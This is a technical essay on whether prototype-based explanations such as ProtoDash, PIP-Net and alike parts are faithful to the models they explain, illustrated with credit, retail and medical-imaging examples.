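Here the selection reaches 26 even with shuffled visit counts, so the 28.5 on the real column is weak evidence. The 21 is much stronger evidence, because the comparable shuffled run stays at 6. The retailer should repeat the shuffling perhaps 100 times to see how much the averages vary. For the left-out shuffled column, the effective sample size does give a reasonable margin of error, because shuffling makes the visit counts unrelated to the weights.

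Outcomes that nobody has recorded yet are the hardest to include in the selection inputs by accident. The experts used this kind of test when they counted 83 new loyalty members among the 100 heaviest prototypes. The retailer could also have compared what prototypes and members spent in 2017. But frequent visitors tend to keep visiting often, so part of any later match would still follow from the inputs.

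## Does agreement with experts show that prototypes are faithful to a model?

If the retailer's prototypes pass every check so far, including those on features that ProtoDash never saw, the retailer has good evidence that the prototypes resemble its loyalty members. It still doesn't know whether they are faithful to a model, because nobody was using them to explain one. Gurumoorthy and colleagues trained a support vector machine partly on the prototypes, but the averages they reported for visits and spending describe the customers, not how the machine made its predictions.

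Faithfulness matters when someone presents prototypes as the reason for a model's decision. IBM's AIX360 toolkit uses ProtoDash this way for loan decisions.

### What ProtoDash sees of a credit model

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe a loan officer who wants to know whether a model was right to recommend approving a customer called Alice. They suggest using ProtoDash to find people who resemble Alice and were also approved. Their guide to choosing a method classes this use as explaining a model's individual decisions, but the toolkit's code puts ProtoDash among the "data explainers", which describe datasets.

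AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial works through such a case with 10,459 applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the applicant's house. A small neural network predicts from 23 features of a credit report whether an applicant will pay on time over two years. It is right for 72 percent of the test cases. The tutorial then selects prototypes in four steps:

1. The network labels every past applicant in the training data "Good" or "Bad".
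2. The tutorial keeps only the past applicants with the same label as the person whose decision it wants to explain.
3. It adds the label to the 23 features as a 24th column.
4. ProtoDash picks five prototypes from the remaining applicants, with the one person as its whole target group.

The 24th column, which appears to carry information about the network, has the same value for everyone in the pool. With a Gaussian kernel, a constant column doesn't change any distance. With the toolkit's default linear kernel, a label of 0 ("Bad") adds nothing to any similarity, while a label of 1 ("Good") adds the same amount to every candidate's gradient. The second case nudges the total weight towards one but doesn't favour any candidate.

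The network therefore affects the selection only by dividing past applicants into two pools. ProtoDash can't distinguish an applicant the network narrowly rejected from one it rejected with confidence, and the selection doesn't depend on which of the 23 features the network uses.

*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) reports that a bank's data science team wanted to know, among other things, whether similar inputs produce the same decision. The paper matches this question to ProtoDash. But the tutorial's procedure can only produce a yes, since it removes everyone with a different decision before the search begins. To answer the question properly, the team would have to search both pools and check whether any close match had the opposite label.

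In the same paper's screenshot of the toolkit's web demonstration, a customer called Robert has three prototypes, all marked "Defaulted". The caption describes them as applicants who were "given the same decision", but a default is something a borrower does, whatever the model predicted. If the demonstration selected these people by their repayment records, its prototypes contain no information about the model.

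### How a clean payment record became a reason for rejection

Applicant 1272 in the tutorial, whom the network rejected, shows how easily someone can read reasons into prototypes. The heaviest prototype has 78 percent of the weight and closely matches the applicant on ten features, six of which concern late payments. The tutorial describes a hypothetical bank employee who turns the application down because the applicant belongs to a group of rejected people "with similar deliquency [sic] behavior".

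Neither the applicant nor the heaviest prototype has any record of late payment, though this explanation is plausible because a loan officer would expect late payment to matter. Both have paid on time on 100 percent of their accounts. According to the tutorial's own description of the data, a higher percentage makes default *less* likely, so this similarity counts in the applicant's favour.

The tutorial also applies the Contrastive Explanations Method to the same network and applicant. This method searches for a small set of increases that would reverse the decision. It found that the network would approve the applicant if three values rose together: the overall risk score from 65 to 81, the average age of the credit record from 52 to 66 months, and the number of satisfactory accounts from 17 to just over 21. None of these directly measures late payment. The network may still use late payment,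 because most of the applicant's late-payment measures were already at their best possible values, which left the method little room to improve them. But the contrastive explanation gives the applicant a reason that fits the network's behaviour, and the prototypes don't.

Arya and colleagues add to the confusion by attaching a "feature importance" to each feature of a prototype:

importance = exp(−|applicant's value − prototype's value| / standard deviation)

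The result is 1 when the two values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula measures similarity and doesn't use the network at all. If the network multiplied a feature by zero, that feature would still get an importance of 1 whenever the applicant and the prototype had the same value. In the tutorial, the standard deviation comes from the five selected prototypes, so a feature's importance for one prototype can change when ProtoDash replaces another.

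### Two models, one set of prototypes

An invented example shows that this problem can arise even with careful reading. A retailer has two models that predict who will join its loyalty programme. The habits model predicts that a customer will join if they make at least 20 visits a year and spend at least $1,000. The postcode model predicts that everyone in postal area N1 will join, and nobody else. The training data contain the first six customers in this table, and the last two are new.

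| Customer | Visits | Spending | Postal area | Habits model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $1,500 | N1 | joins | joins |
| 2 | 26 | $1,300 | N1 | joins | joins |
| 3 | 22 | $1,200 | N1 | joins | joins |
| 4 | 6 | $200 | S1 | doesn't join | doesn't join |
| 5 | 4 | $150 | S1 | doesn't join | doesn't join |
| 6 | 2 | $90 | S1 | doesn't join | doesn't join |
| 7 (new) | 28 | $1,400 | S1 | joins | doesn't join |
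| 8 (new) | 3 | $100 | N1 | doesn't join | joins |

Perhaps the shop first offered fast delivery only in N1, so all its regular shoppers live there. Postal area is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it.

The retailer now uses ProtoDash to explain the predicted joiners. ProtoDash receives the same customers, features and labels for both models, so it returns the same prototypes with the same weights. Whichever of the first three customers it picks, the average will be between 22 and 30 visits and between $1,200 and $1,500 in spending. Experts who expect loyal customers to shop often and spend a lot will approve of the prototypes for both models, although the habits model uses exactly those two features and the postcode model uses neither.

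A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Both models are certain to pass, so a retailer that thought there was a 70 percent chance that its model used shopping habits should still put the chance at 70 percent after the check. A longer profile wouldn't help. If the retailer added postal area, it would find 100 percent of the weight on customers from N1 for both models.

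The profile shows what sort of customer the model picks out in the training data. If the predicted joiners turned out to visit twice a year, the retailer would have good reason to investigate. But the profile can't show why the model picks those customers, or whom it will pick when shopping habits and postal area are no longer correlated.

Different models can be about equally accurate on the credit data. In the tutorial, a pair of simple rules that use only two features are right for 69.7 percent of test cases, and an additive model that uses 14 features is right for 72.6 percent. The neural network, with all 23 features available, is right for 72.2 percent. These models may still disagree about individual applicants, so this isn't a real case of the two-model example. But a lender who knew only that a model was about 72 percent accurate could not work out which features it relied on.

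### Do models that agree have the same reasons?

Someone might object that two models that make the same predictions should be explained in the same way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg write that much research on faithfulness relies on a similar assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. ProtoDash would seem to do well by that standard.

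The objection fails because the two models agree only on the training data. They disagree about customer 7, a frequent shopper in S1, and customer 8, who lives in N1 and hardly shops. The assumption concerns models that agree in general, and running ProtoDash only on customers for whom the models agree cannot show whether they agree in general.

If two models agreed on every possible customer, it would matter much less which one the retailer had. It might still matter to a researcher who wanted to understand or alter how the model works, and no test of predictions could show which of the two it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about substitute models, which researchers build to imitate a language model with parts that are easier to read. Matching outputs can't show that the readable parts correspond to anything in the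 original.

Šekrst and Geld want a check to be able to refute a wrong explanation. In their example, researchers suspected that Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model, worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas". The researchers replaced that internal feature with one for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If their explanation had been wrong, the answer might well have stayed the same. The profile check can't fail in a comparable way, because a model's reliance on postal area doesn't change the averages for visits or spending.

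Customer 7 makes a better test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation. An observer who had seen the retailer's prototypes and profile would probably expect the model to predict that customer 7 will join. That is right for the habits model but wrong for the postcode model, so the prototypes would help the observer predict the first model and mislead them about the second.

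Arya and colleagues (2022) describe a related test, used in a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Data scientists saw explanations of credit models without the predictions, which they had to work out. Their accuracy determined 70 percent of an entry's score and their speed the other 30 percent. They had domain knowledge, but nobody asked them whether the explanations seemed sensible.

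### Why expert approval is the wrong test

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures only plausibility. People who ask for an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only compare the explanation with what they would expect a sensible model to do, not with what the model actually does. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that use the correct answers to a task. A good method must also explain a model's mistakes, and a mistaken prediction may have reasons that no expert would give.

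An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

A loan officer could benefit from bad prototypes in a similar way. If the prototypes looked strange mostly for applicants the network misjudged, the officer would learn to overrule the network in those cases. The bank would make fewer mistakes, but the officer would still not know which features the network uses.

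Experts can still help to design a test of faithfulness. The retailer's experts, for example, could point out that postal area and shopping habits are correlated in the training data, and suggest looking for frequent shoppers in S1. The result would then depend on the model's predictions.

### Four combinations

An explanation can match the experts' view or not, and it can be faithful or not. All four combinations are possible:

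| | The explanation reflects what the model uses | The explanation doesn't reflect what the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree with it** | The model uses features that experts consider sensible. | The model may be using a shortcut, and the explanation hides it. |
| **Experts disagree with it** | The model is flawed, or it has found something the experts don't know. | The selection may be faulty. The model could be good or bad. |

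A profile with high visits and spending belongs in the top left cell for the habits model and in the top right for the postcode model. The experts see the same profile in both cases. The top right cell is the most dangerous because nobody has a reason to look further when the experts agree with the profile. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. They think this may be the worst possible case, since the judge will mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning when making a decision with legal consequences.

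An accurate explanation of the postcode model would be "this customer lives in N1". Experts would rightly reject it because the model is bad, but the explanation exposes a fault that the shopping profile concealed. A retailer that chose its explanation methods by expert approval would discard the accurate explanation in favour of the misleading one. AI Explainability 360's tutorial partly recognises this, noting that its contrastive explanations need not agree with intuition and that an unacceptable one may be a sign that the model needs debugging. That advice works only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, the bank may end up changing a model that had nothing wrong with it.

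Experts can also reject a faithful explanation of a good model. Suppose customers who return many items are especially loyal, because they order several sizes and keep one. Experts who see returns as a sign of dissatisfaction might object to a model that uses this pattern. The retailer can settle this by checking whether the model predicts well for new customers with many returns.

When an explanation is both unconvincing and unfaithful, the problem may be the data, the kernel or the number of prototypes. If the retailer's kernel had the wrong width, ProtoDash might represent the predicted joiners by a few odd customers who rarely visit. The habits model would then look absurd even though it was working as intended. Since a mismatch could come from either the model or the explanation, the retailer should check the prototype selection before retraining the model.

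Karolczak and Stefanowski see mismatches as one of the main benefits of prototypes. People compare a prototype with their own idea of a typical case, and a mismatch makes them think more carefully. This is a good argument for showing prototypes to experts, but it doesn't help with the postcode model, because its prototypes look the way experts expect.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also claim that prototypes confirm that a model isn't relying on spurious correlations in parts of the data with few examples. Even if that is right, a shortcut can also hold where examples are plentiful, as postal area does for all six customers in the training data. Their scheme allows for this gap, because they use importance scores for features, counterfactuals for the decision boundary, and prototypes for the distribution of the data. They recommend using prototypes together with a check of individual features.

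The table simplifies faithfulness by treating it as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, since every explanation leaves something out. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A shopping profile might describe a mixed model well enough for most customers but fail for those who have just moved to N1.

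### Testing whether similar examples depend on the model

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested explanations that justify a prediction by pointing to the most similar training example. They used three tests, which they presented as minimal requirements, to compare 14 ways of measuring similarity.

The model randomisation test checks the faithfulness of a similarity measure. The researchers use the measure to rank all the training examples by their similarity to a test case, first using a trained model and then using an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure probably doesn't depend on the model. Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, and a measure that depends on the model should give a correlation close to zero.

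The other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the most similar training example must belong to the class that the model predicted. A model that labels a picture as a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog would fail. For the identical subclass test, the researchers randomly group the original classes into two large ones and train a model to tell these apart. A cat and a frog might then both belong to class A, but a frog is still a poor explanation for a cat. The most similar example must therefore come from the same original class. This test includes only cases that the model classified correctly.

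Hanawa and colleagues used logistic regression and neural networks on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They ran each test ten times, with 500 randomly chosen test cases each time. The last two columns give average success rates.

| What the measure compares | Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Euclidean distance | failed | 62% | 64% |
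| Raw inputs | cosine | failed | 67% | 62% |
| Raw inputs | dot product | failed | 34% | 35% |
| Last hidden layer | Euclidean distance | passed | 88% | 63% |
| Last hidden layer | cosine | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Last hidden layer | dot product | failed | 58% | 28% |
| All hidden layers | Euclidean distance | failed | 85% | 69% |
| All hidden layers | cosine | failed | 87% | 74% |
| All hidden layers | dot product | failed | 63% | 49% |
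| Gradients | influence function | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Gradients | relative influence function | passed | 78% | 66% |
| Gradients | Fisher kernel | passed | 23% | 18% |
| Gradients | dot product | passed | 70% | 40% |
| Gradients | cosine | passed | 99.6% | 75% |

A hidden layer is a set of numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. In this table, a gradient is the direction in which training on an example would change the model's parameters.

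The raw-input measures automatically fail the randomisation test. They don't involve the model, so the correlation is exactly 1 when the model is replaced. For a single applicant, ProtoDash on raw features uses the same measures to choose its first prototype, which is the candidate with the smallest Euclidean distance under a Gaussian kernel or the largest dot product under a linear kernel.

Using a random network would change the output of the loan tutorial's procedure, because different predictions would put different people in the "Good" and "Bad" pools. But the ranking of applicants by similarity would stay the same. The procedure also always passes the identical class test, because it first removes everyone in the other class.

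Judging these measures by how sensible their examples look would favor one that ignores the model over one that depends on it. Euclidean distance on raw inputs uses no information about the model, yet it finds an example from the right subclass 64 percent of the time, about as often as the same distance in the last hidden layer (63 percent). The Fisher kernel, which depends on the model, finds one only 18 percent of the time.

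Hanawa and colleagues traced the poor results of the Fisher kernel, the influence function and the gradient dot product to a few training examples with very large gradients. These measures kept selecting the same examples whatever the test case was. Cosine similarity avoids this by comparing only the gradients' directions. Dot products on raw inputs also favour extreme records, which may be why the loan tutorial's five prototypes for applicant 1272 include someone with 66 credit inquiries in six months, while the applicant had five.

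The cosine of gradients did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Even so, it can fail to separate the habits model from the postcode model. For logistic regression, they show that it reduces to a product:

similarity = cosine of the two prediction errors × cosine of the two raw inputs

A prediction error is the difference between the model's probabilities and the label. Suppose both of the retailer's models are logistic regressions, one using a column for "frequent big spender" and the other a column for "lives in N1". The columns are identical for the six training customers, so the models can give those customers identical probabilities. The prediction errors are then the same, as are the raw inputs, so the measure will pick the same examples for both models, even though it passed the randomisation test.

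There is another reason why passing that test is weak evidence. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied a version of it for maps that show which parts of an image mattered to a network. They found that maps of random noise get excellent scores, because noise from one model doesn't resemble noise from another. A method that picked training examples at random would score well for the same reason. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising some layers can leave much of a network's behaviour unchanged, in which case a faithful explanation should stay similar too. This second finding comes from image maps and partly randomised networks, so it applies less directly to Hanawa and colleagues' comparison with a completely untrained model.

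### Choosing prototypes inside the model

Hanawa and colleagues' results support Poché and colleagues' suggestion that similarity should take the model into account. The bank could compare applicants by the ten numbers that its small network computes in its only hidden layer, instead of by their 23 features. ProtoDash would work on these numbers as it did before.

Tree-based models, which are common for tabular data, offer a similar option. TensorFlow's tutorial *Proximities and Prototypes with Random Forests* uses a measure by Leo Breiman, who developed the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The proximity of two examples is the share of trees that sort them into the same final group. A forest that never splits on postal area can't separate two customers who differ only in postal area, so the measure reflects at least some of what the model ignores.

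In the retailer's case, the change allows the two models to have different prototypes. Suppose the postcode model's last hidden layer contains a single number, 1 for N1 and 0 for S1. The three predicted joiners then have the same value, so the kernel can't distinguish them. ProtoDash picks any one of them, gives it a weight of 1, and can't improve the result by adding another. The habits model's hidden layer reflects visits and spending, so the three customers differ and ProtoDash may need more than one.

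The experts will still approve of both sets. Every N1 customer in the training data makes at least 22 visits and spends at least $1,200, so the single prototype for the postcode model looks like an excellent loyal customer.

The check becomes useful if the retailer adds customer 8, who lives in N1 but made only three visits, to the source group. The postcode model's hidden layer represents customer 8 and the predicted joiners identically, so customer 8 is as good a prototype as customer 1. If ProtoDash picks customer 8, the profile shows three visits and $100, and the experts will want to know why. With the habits model, customer 8 would be a very poor match. Because the postcode model's candidates are tied, the retailer should look at all the customers the model represents as nearly identical to a prototype, not only the one ProtoDash picks. If the data contain no such customers, the retailer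 can change or remove a feature and see whether the prediction changes.

Internal similarity also depends on the layer used. Euclidean distance and cosine passed the randomisation test in the last hidden layer but failed it when Hanawa and colleagues combined all the layers. On some datasets, the rankings from the measures that failed correlated above 0.7 between trained and random networks. One likely reason is that even a random network tends to give similar numbers to similar inputs, especially in its early layers.

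The last hidden layer may also contain information that the model never uses. If the final step gives one of the loan network's ten hidden numbers almost no weight, that number will barely affect the decision, but it can still affect the distance between two applicants. The bank could reduce this problem by multiplying each hidden number by its weight in the final step before computing distances.

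The problem of interpretation is harder to solve. Even when the network treats two applicants as similar, the loan officer sees only two rows of 23 features and has to guess which features made the applicants similar. An officer who expects late payments to matter will look at them first, as the tutorial's imagined employee did with applicant 1272.

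## How can one find out which prototypes and features a model relies on?

One way to avoid such guesswork is to change part of the input or one of the prototypes and see whether the prediction changes. Medical imaging researchers have occasionally tried this with prototypes.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, surveyed 486 medical imaging studies that use prototypes, with a last update in November 2026. Most of the prototypes they discuss as explanations are small patches of training images, not complete examples. They recommend testing such explanations at five levels:

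1. **Branch to prediction.** Some models combine prototypes with other information. Does the prediction change when someone turns the prototype branch off?
2. **Region to prototype.** Does the similarity to the prototype fall when someone removes the highlighted region of the image?
3. **Prototype to prediction.** Does the prediction change when someone removes the prototype?
4. **Prototype to clinical concept.** Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
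5. **Explanation to clinician.** Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

Levels 2 and 3 test faithfulness, and the profile check belongs at level 4. Passing one level doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, a prototype may respond to exactly the region that the explanation highlights but have too little weight in the final step to affect the answer.

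Le and colleagues analysed 101 core studies and found 26 that display their prototypes as image parts or whole cases. Only four of these test whether the explanations are faithful, and none covers both level 2 and level 3. The other 22 show a few hand-picked images, check whether heatmaps overlap with lesions that experts marked, or report scores for the prototypes themselves.

The count describes new methods better than everyday practice. For the two largest tasks, classifying and segmenting images, the core includes only studies that changed the prototype design and appeared in well-ranked journals or conferences. The survey also excludes studies that use only tabular data.

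### When removing a prototype can change the answer

All four studies test networks that compute their output from prototypes. Such a network measures how strongly each prototype is present in a new image, multiplies that by the prototype's weight for each class, and adds up the results. Setting a weight to zero changes the sum and may change the prediction.

ProtoDash chose the prototypes for the loan network in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial after the network was trained, and the network never compares an applicant with them. Deleting the prototype with the largest weight from the list would therefore leave every prediction unchanged, whether or not the list was a good explanation. Deleting that prototype's record from the training data and retraining the network would instead measure the record's influence on training.

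Models that combine prototypes with other information are harder to test, because a change in the input can affect the prediction through the prototypes or through the other information. Level 1 is meant for these models. If turning off the whole prototype branch makes no difference to the prediction, there is little point in studying individual prototypes.

### PIP-Net and its switches

PIP-Net classifies images by their prototypical parts. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) compare the network to a sparse scoring sheet, on which each part found in an image adds points to a class. The sheet is sparse because most of the weights are zero, so a person has only a few prototypes to inspect for each class.

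Suppose such a network classifies photographs of moles, and many harmless moles in its training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. The network might learn these three prototypes:

| Prototype | Class it supports | Presence in the photograph | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even colour | harmless | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Coloured patch | harmless | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Irregular edge | malignant | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |

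The mole gets 5 points for "harmless" and 2.7 for "malignant", so the network classifies it as harmless. Switching off the patch prototype lowers the "harmless" score to 1 point, which changes the classification to "malignant". This shows that the network was relying on the patch as a shortcut, and it also corrects the error for this photograph.

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta et al., 2023) applied the network to skin lesion images and X-rays. The researchers added artefacts to images and turned prototypes off, and checked how the predictions changed each time.

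The two interventions complement each other. Adding a coloured patch to a photograph of a malignant mole shows whether a patch can change the answer, but not how. Turning off the patch prototype shows whether the answer depends on that prototype, which may not actually represent patches. A person named it after looking at a few examples, and it might respond to any bright, uniform area. The evidence that the model uses patches as a shortcut is much stronger if adding the patch raises the prototype's presence and changes the answer, and turning the prototype off changes the answer back.

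Switching off prototypes one at a time can be misleading when some are redundant. If two prototypes respond to coloured patches and either is enough to decide the model's answer, switching off just one leaves the answer unchanged, so a tester would wrongly conclude that patches don't matter. It is safer to also switch off related prototypes together.

Adding an artefact doesn't require the model to have prototypes, so the retailer could test any model in a similar way, for instance by changing a customer's postal area from S1 to N1.

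A model with switches still has to predict well. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports an attempt to use PIP-Net on 668 chest X-rays with 14 possible labels. The trained network gave meaningful predictions for only two labels. It scored 0.84 for "no finding" and 0.61 for "support devices" on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A faithful explanation of its predictions for the other 12 labels would be of little use, although one failed attempt doesn't show that PIP-Net can't work on chest X-rays.

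### Covering parts of an image

The other three studies that test faithfulness change the image and leave the prototypes alone.

*This looks more like that* (2021) concerns level 2, the link between a region and a prototype. Its method traces a prototype's similarity score back through the network, layer by layer, to find how much each pixel contributed. The test of the resulting map is to replace the pixels it marks as unimportant. If the map is right, the similarity score should barely change.

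The test in *MProtoNet* (2023), a study of brain tumours in three-dimensional scans, instead starts by removing the points that the explanation marks as most important, and tracks the prediction as more points are removed. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should fall early and steeply.

*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) begins with a fault in ProtoPNet, the first well-known network of this kind. ProtoPNet draws a box around the part of an image that best matches a prototype, but the numbers it compares can depend on a far larger area, up to 427 by 427 pixels with a common type of network. The scans in this study measured 496 by 496 pixels, so the network could be using most of the image even when the box was small.

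Their own network, Proto-BagNet, computes each comparison from a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. They trained it to detect drusen, small fatty deposits under the retina, using five prototypes for diseased eyes and five for healthy ones. For each prototype, the network uses the five best-matching squares in the scan.

To test faithfulness, they covered everything except these squares in 498 test scans and ran the network again. At most 50 squares stayed visible, or about 22 percent of the image. The network separated diseased from healthy scans almost exactly as well as before, with scores of 0.9918 and 0.9916 on the same measure as above.

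This result was almost guaranteed because Proto-BagNet computes its answer only from those squares. Covering the rest of the image could change the answer only if the covering itself matched a prototype. The test confirms that the design works as intended, which is useful because ProtoPNet could well have failed it.

They also covered the squares that matched disease prototypes. In diseased eyes, the average predicted probability of drusen fell by 0.42 from 0.96. Covering the squares that matched healthy prototypes raised the probability in healthy eyes by 0.27. This test's design didn't fix the size of the change in advance, so the results are better evidence that the prototypes affect the answers.

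The small squares made the network less accurate. Proto-BagNet classified 96.8 percent of the test scans correctly and ProtoPNet 99.8 percent, which is about 16 errors compared with one. Some of the difference may come from other changes that Djoumessi and colleagues made to the network.

### Finding the features that matter in a row of a table

One can see fairly clearly what a network compared when the prototype is a square of a scan, but not when it is a row of a table, because the row may contain dozens of features and the model may use only a few. Karolczak and Stefanowski try to solve this problem with "alike parts", the features that are important to a model for both the case in question and its nearest prototype. They introduced the method in *This part looks alike this* (2025) and extended it in *Alike Parts* (2026).

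They tested it on random forests, choosing prototypes by how often the trees put two examples in the same final group. The method needs a separate attribution method to score each feature's effect on a single prediction. They mostly use SHAP, which averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

Finding the alike parts takes four steps:

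1. Compute an importance score φ for every feature, for the case and for its nearest prototype.
2. Square the scores and divide each by the total, so that each set adds up to one: normalised importance = φ² / Σφ².
3. Multiply the case's normalised importance by the prototype's, feature by feature.
4. Keep the features whose product is above the average product.

Multiplication matters here because a feature gets a high product only if it is important to both. Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate the procedure with a forest that judges the quality of apples. The table starts from their importance scores and applies the formula:

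| Feature | Score, apple | Score, prototype | Normalised, apple | Normalised, prototype | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.283 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Weight | −1.08 | −0.20 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.109 | 0.450 | 0.049 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.070 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Juiciness | 0.19 | −0.52 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 0.234 |
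| Acidity | 0.31 | −0.52 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

The average product is 0.042, so the formula keeps ripeness and, narrowly, sweetness. Both papers also keep size, but the products they print (0.18 for size, 0.27 for sweetness and 0.51 for ripeness) don't follow from the formula and the scores beside them. Dropping size fits the method's purpose, because size accounts for 28 percent of the squared importance for the apple but less than 5 percent for the prototype.

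*Alike Parts* also considers replacing the product with one minus the difference between the two normalised scores. This is risky because a feature that is unimportant in both examples gets a high value when its two scores are close to zero. For the same apple, acidity would rank first with 0.99, and sweetness would drop out. Multiplication gave the best results in the paper's own comparison, which used one selection algorithm with SHAP.

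Squaring also removes the sign of the scores. If high spending pushed a customer's prediction towards joining and low spending pushed the prototype's prediction away from joining, spending could still count as a feature on which the two are alike. An analyst should therefore report the signs too.

A feature can be among the alike parts even when its values differ. In the diabetes data, age is among the alike parts for a person who is 36 and a prototype who is 51. This is almost the opposite of the "feature importance" in IBM's AIX360 toolkit, which compares only the values, without using the model.

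### Age and diabetes

Karolczak and Stefanowski also build importance into the choice of prototypes. The usual objective is the sum of the distances from each example to its nearest prototype, which the algorithm makes as small as possible. They extend it to:

total = Σ (distance to the prototype + β × overlap in importance)

The overlap is the sum of the products from step 3, and β controls how much it counts.

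On the diabetes data, this changed the explanations. For the 36-year-old, the original prototype shared only one important feature, glucose. The new prototype also shared age and a score for family history. *Alike Parts* reports that, across the whole set of prototypes, age appeared among the important features only when the objective included importance.

The authors point out that age and family history are established risk factors. The new explanations therefore agree with experts again, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful. Choosing different prototypes doesn't alter the forest, so the forest can't have started to use age between the two runs. The analyst only looked at the importance scores for a different set of people. Averaging the scores over many cases is a better way to find out how much a forest uses age overall than relying on a few prototypes.

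The overlap term in the extended objective also has an odd sign. Because the algorithm makes the total small, adding the overlap penalises a prototype for sharing important features with the people it represents. *Alike Parts* describes this as a way to make the prototypes more varied. But in the earlier paper, the importance of the shared features tended to rise with β, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty on sharing.

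To test the prototypes, *Alike Parts* measures fidelity, the proportion of new cases whose nearest prototype has the label that the forest predicts. The experiments covered 18 combinations of six datasets and three selection algorithms. With SHAP scores in the objective, fidelity rose in seven combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in three. With Tree Interpreter, another attribution method, it rose in eight, fell in seven and stayed the same in three. The paper's significance test found only a tendency towards improvement (p ≈ 0.068).

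Even that tendency may be too favourable, because the settings were chosen for the highest fidelity on the test data and the extended objective has more settings to try. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the forest relies on the highlighted features. A set of prototypes can reproduce the forest's predictions while the alike parts point to features that the forest barely uses.

### Comparing the experts' list with the model's

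Alike parts, unlike the profile check, let the retailer compare the features that experts say should matter with those that the model seems to rely on, according to the attribution method. If only the experts list a feature, the model may be ignoring it. A feature that only the attribution method lists may be a shortcut, or something the experts don't know about.

For example, the retailer's habits model and postcode model share the same prototypes and feature profile. If we count "joins" as 1 and "doesn't join" as 0, we can compute SHAP scores for any of the three N1 customers in the training data.

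The calculation needs values for the features that it hasn't yet revealed. One option is to copy them from any training customer, picked at random. Another is to copy them only from customers who match on the features already revealed. This choice has a large effect:

| Model | Source of the hidden values | Visits | Spending | Postal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Any customer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
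| Postcode | Any customer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Habits | Matching customers | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Postcode | Matching customers | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the hidden values come from any customer, the alike parts are visits and spending for the habits model and postal area for the postcode model. Experts who listed visits and spending as important would see at once that the postcode model uses a different feature.

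When the values come from matching customers, the two models have identical scores. Every customer in the training data who makes 30 visits lives in N1, so visits get credit even in a model that doesn't use them. All three products are then equal, so none is above the average and the method highlights nothing for either model.

Copying values from any customer is better for finding out what a model computes, but it creates customers unlike anyone in the training data, such as those who make 30 visits and spend $90. A complex model may behave strangely on them.

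The comparison with experts is therefore only as reliable as the attribution method. *Alike Parts* gives some idea of how much the choice of method can matter. For one selection algorithm on the diabetes data, fidelity was 0.95 with SHAP and 0.83 with Tree Interpreter, compared with 0.88 for the original objective.

A retailer with weighted prototypes could also compute an importance profile alongside the feature profile. Suppose two prototypes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and postal area accounts for 90 percent of the normalised importance for the heavier one and 50 percent for the other. The weighted average for postal area is 74 percent. Even if the feature profile showed high visits and spending, the retailer would be warned that the model relies mostly on postal area. The retailer should confirm this by changing the postal area in real customers' records and seeing how the predictions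 change.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Different tests of faithfulness can give opposite verdicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that score a model's input features or name the most important ones. They prove that any two of these three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

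- **Sufficiency** measures how far the model's score falls when only the named features remain. A small fall is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** measures how far the score falls when someone removes the named features. A large fall is good.
- **Infidelity** compares the changes that the importance scores predict with the changes that actually occur. A small error is good.

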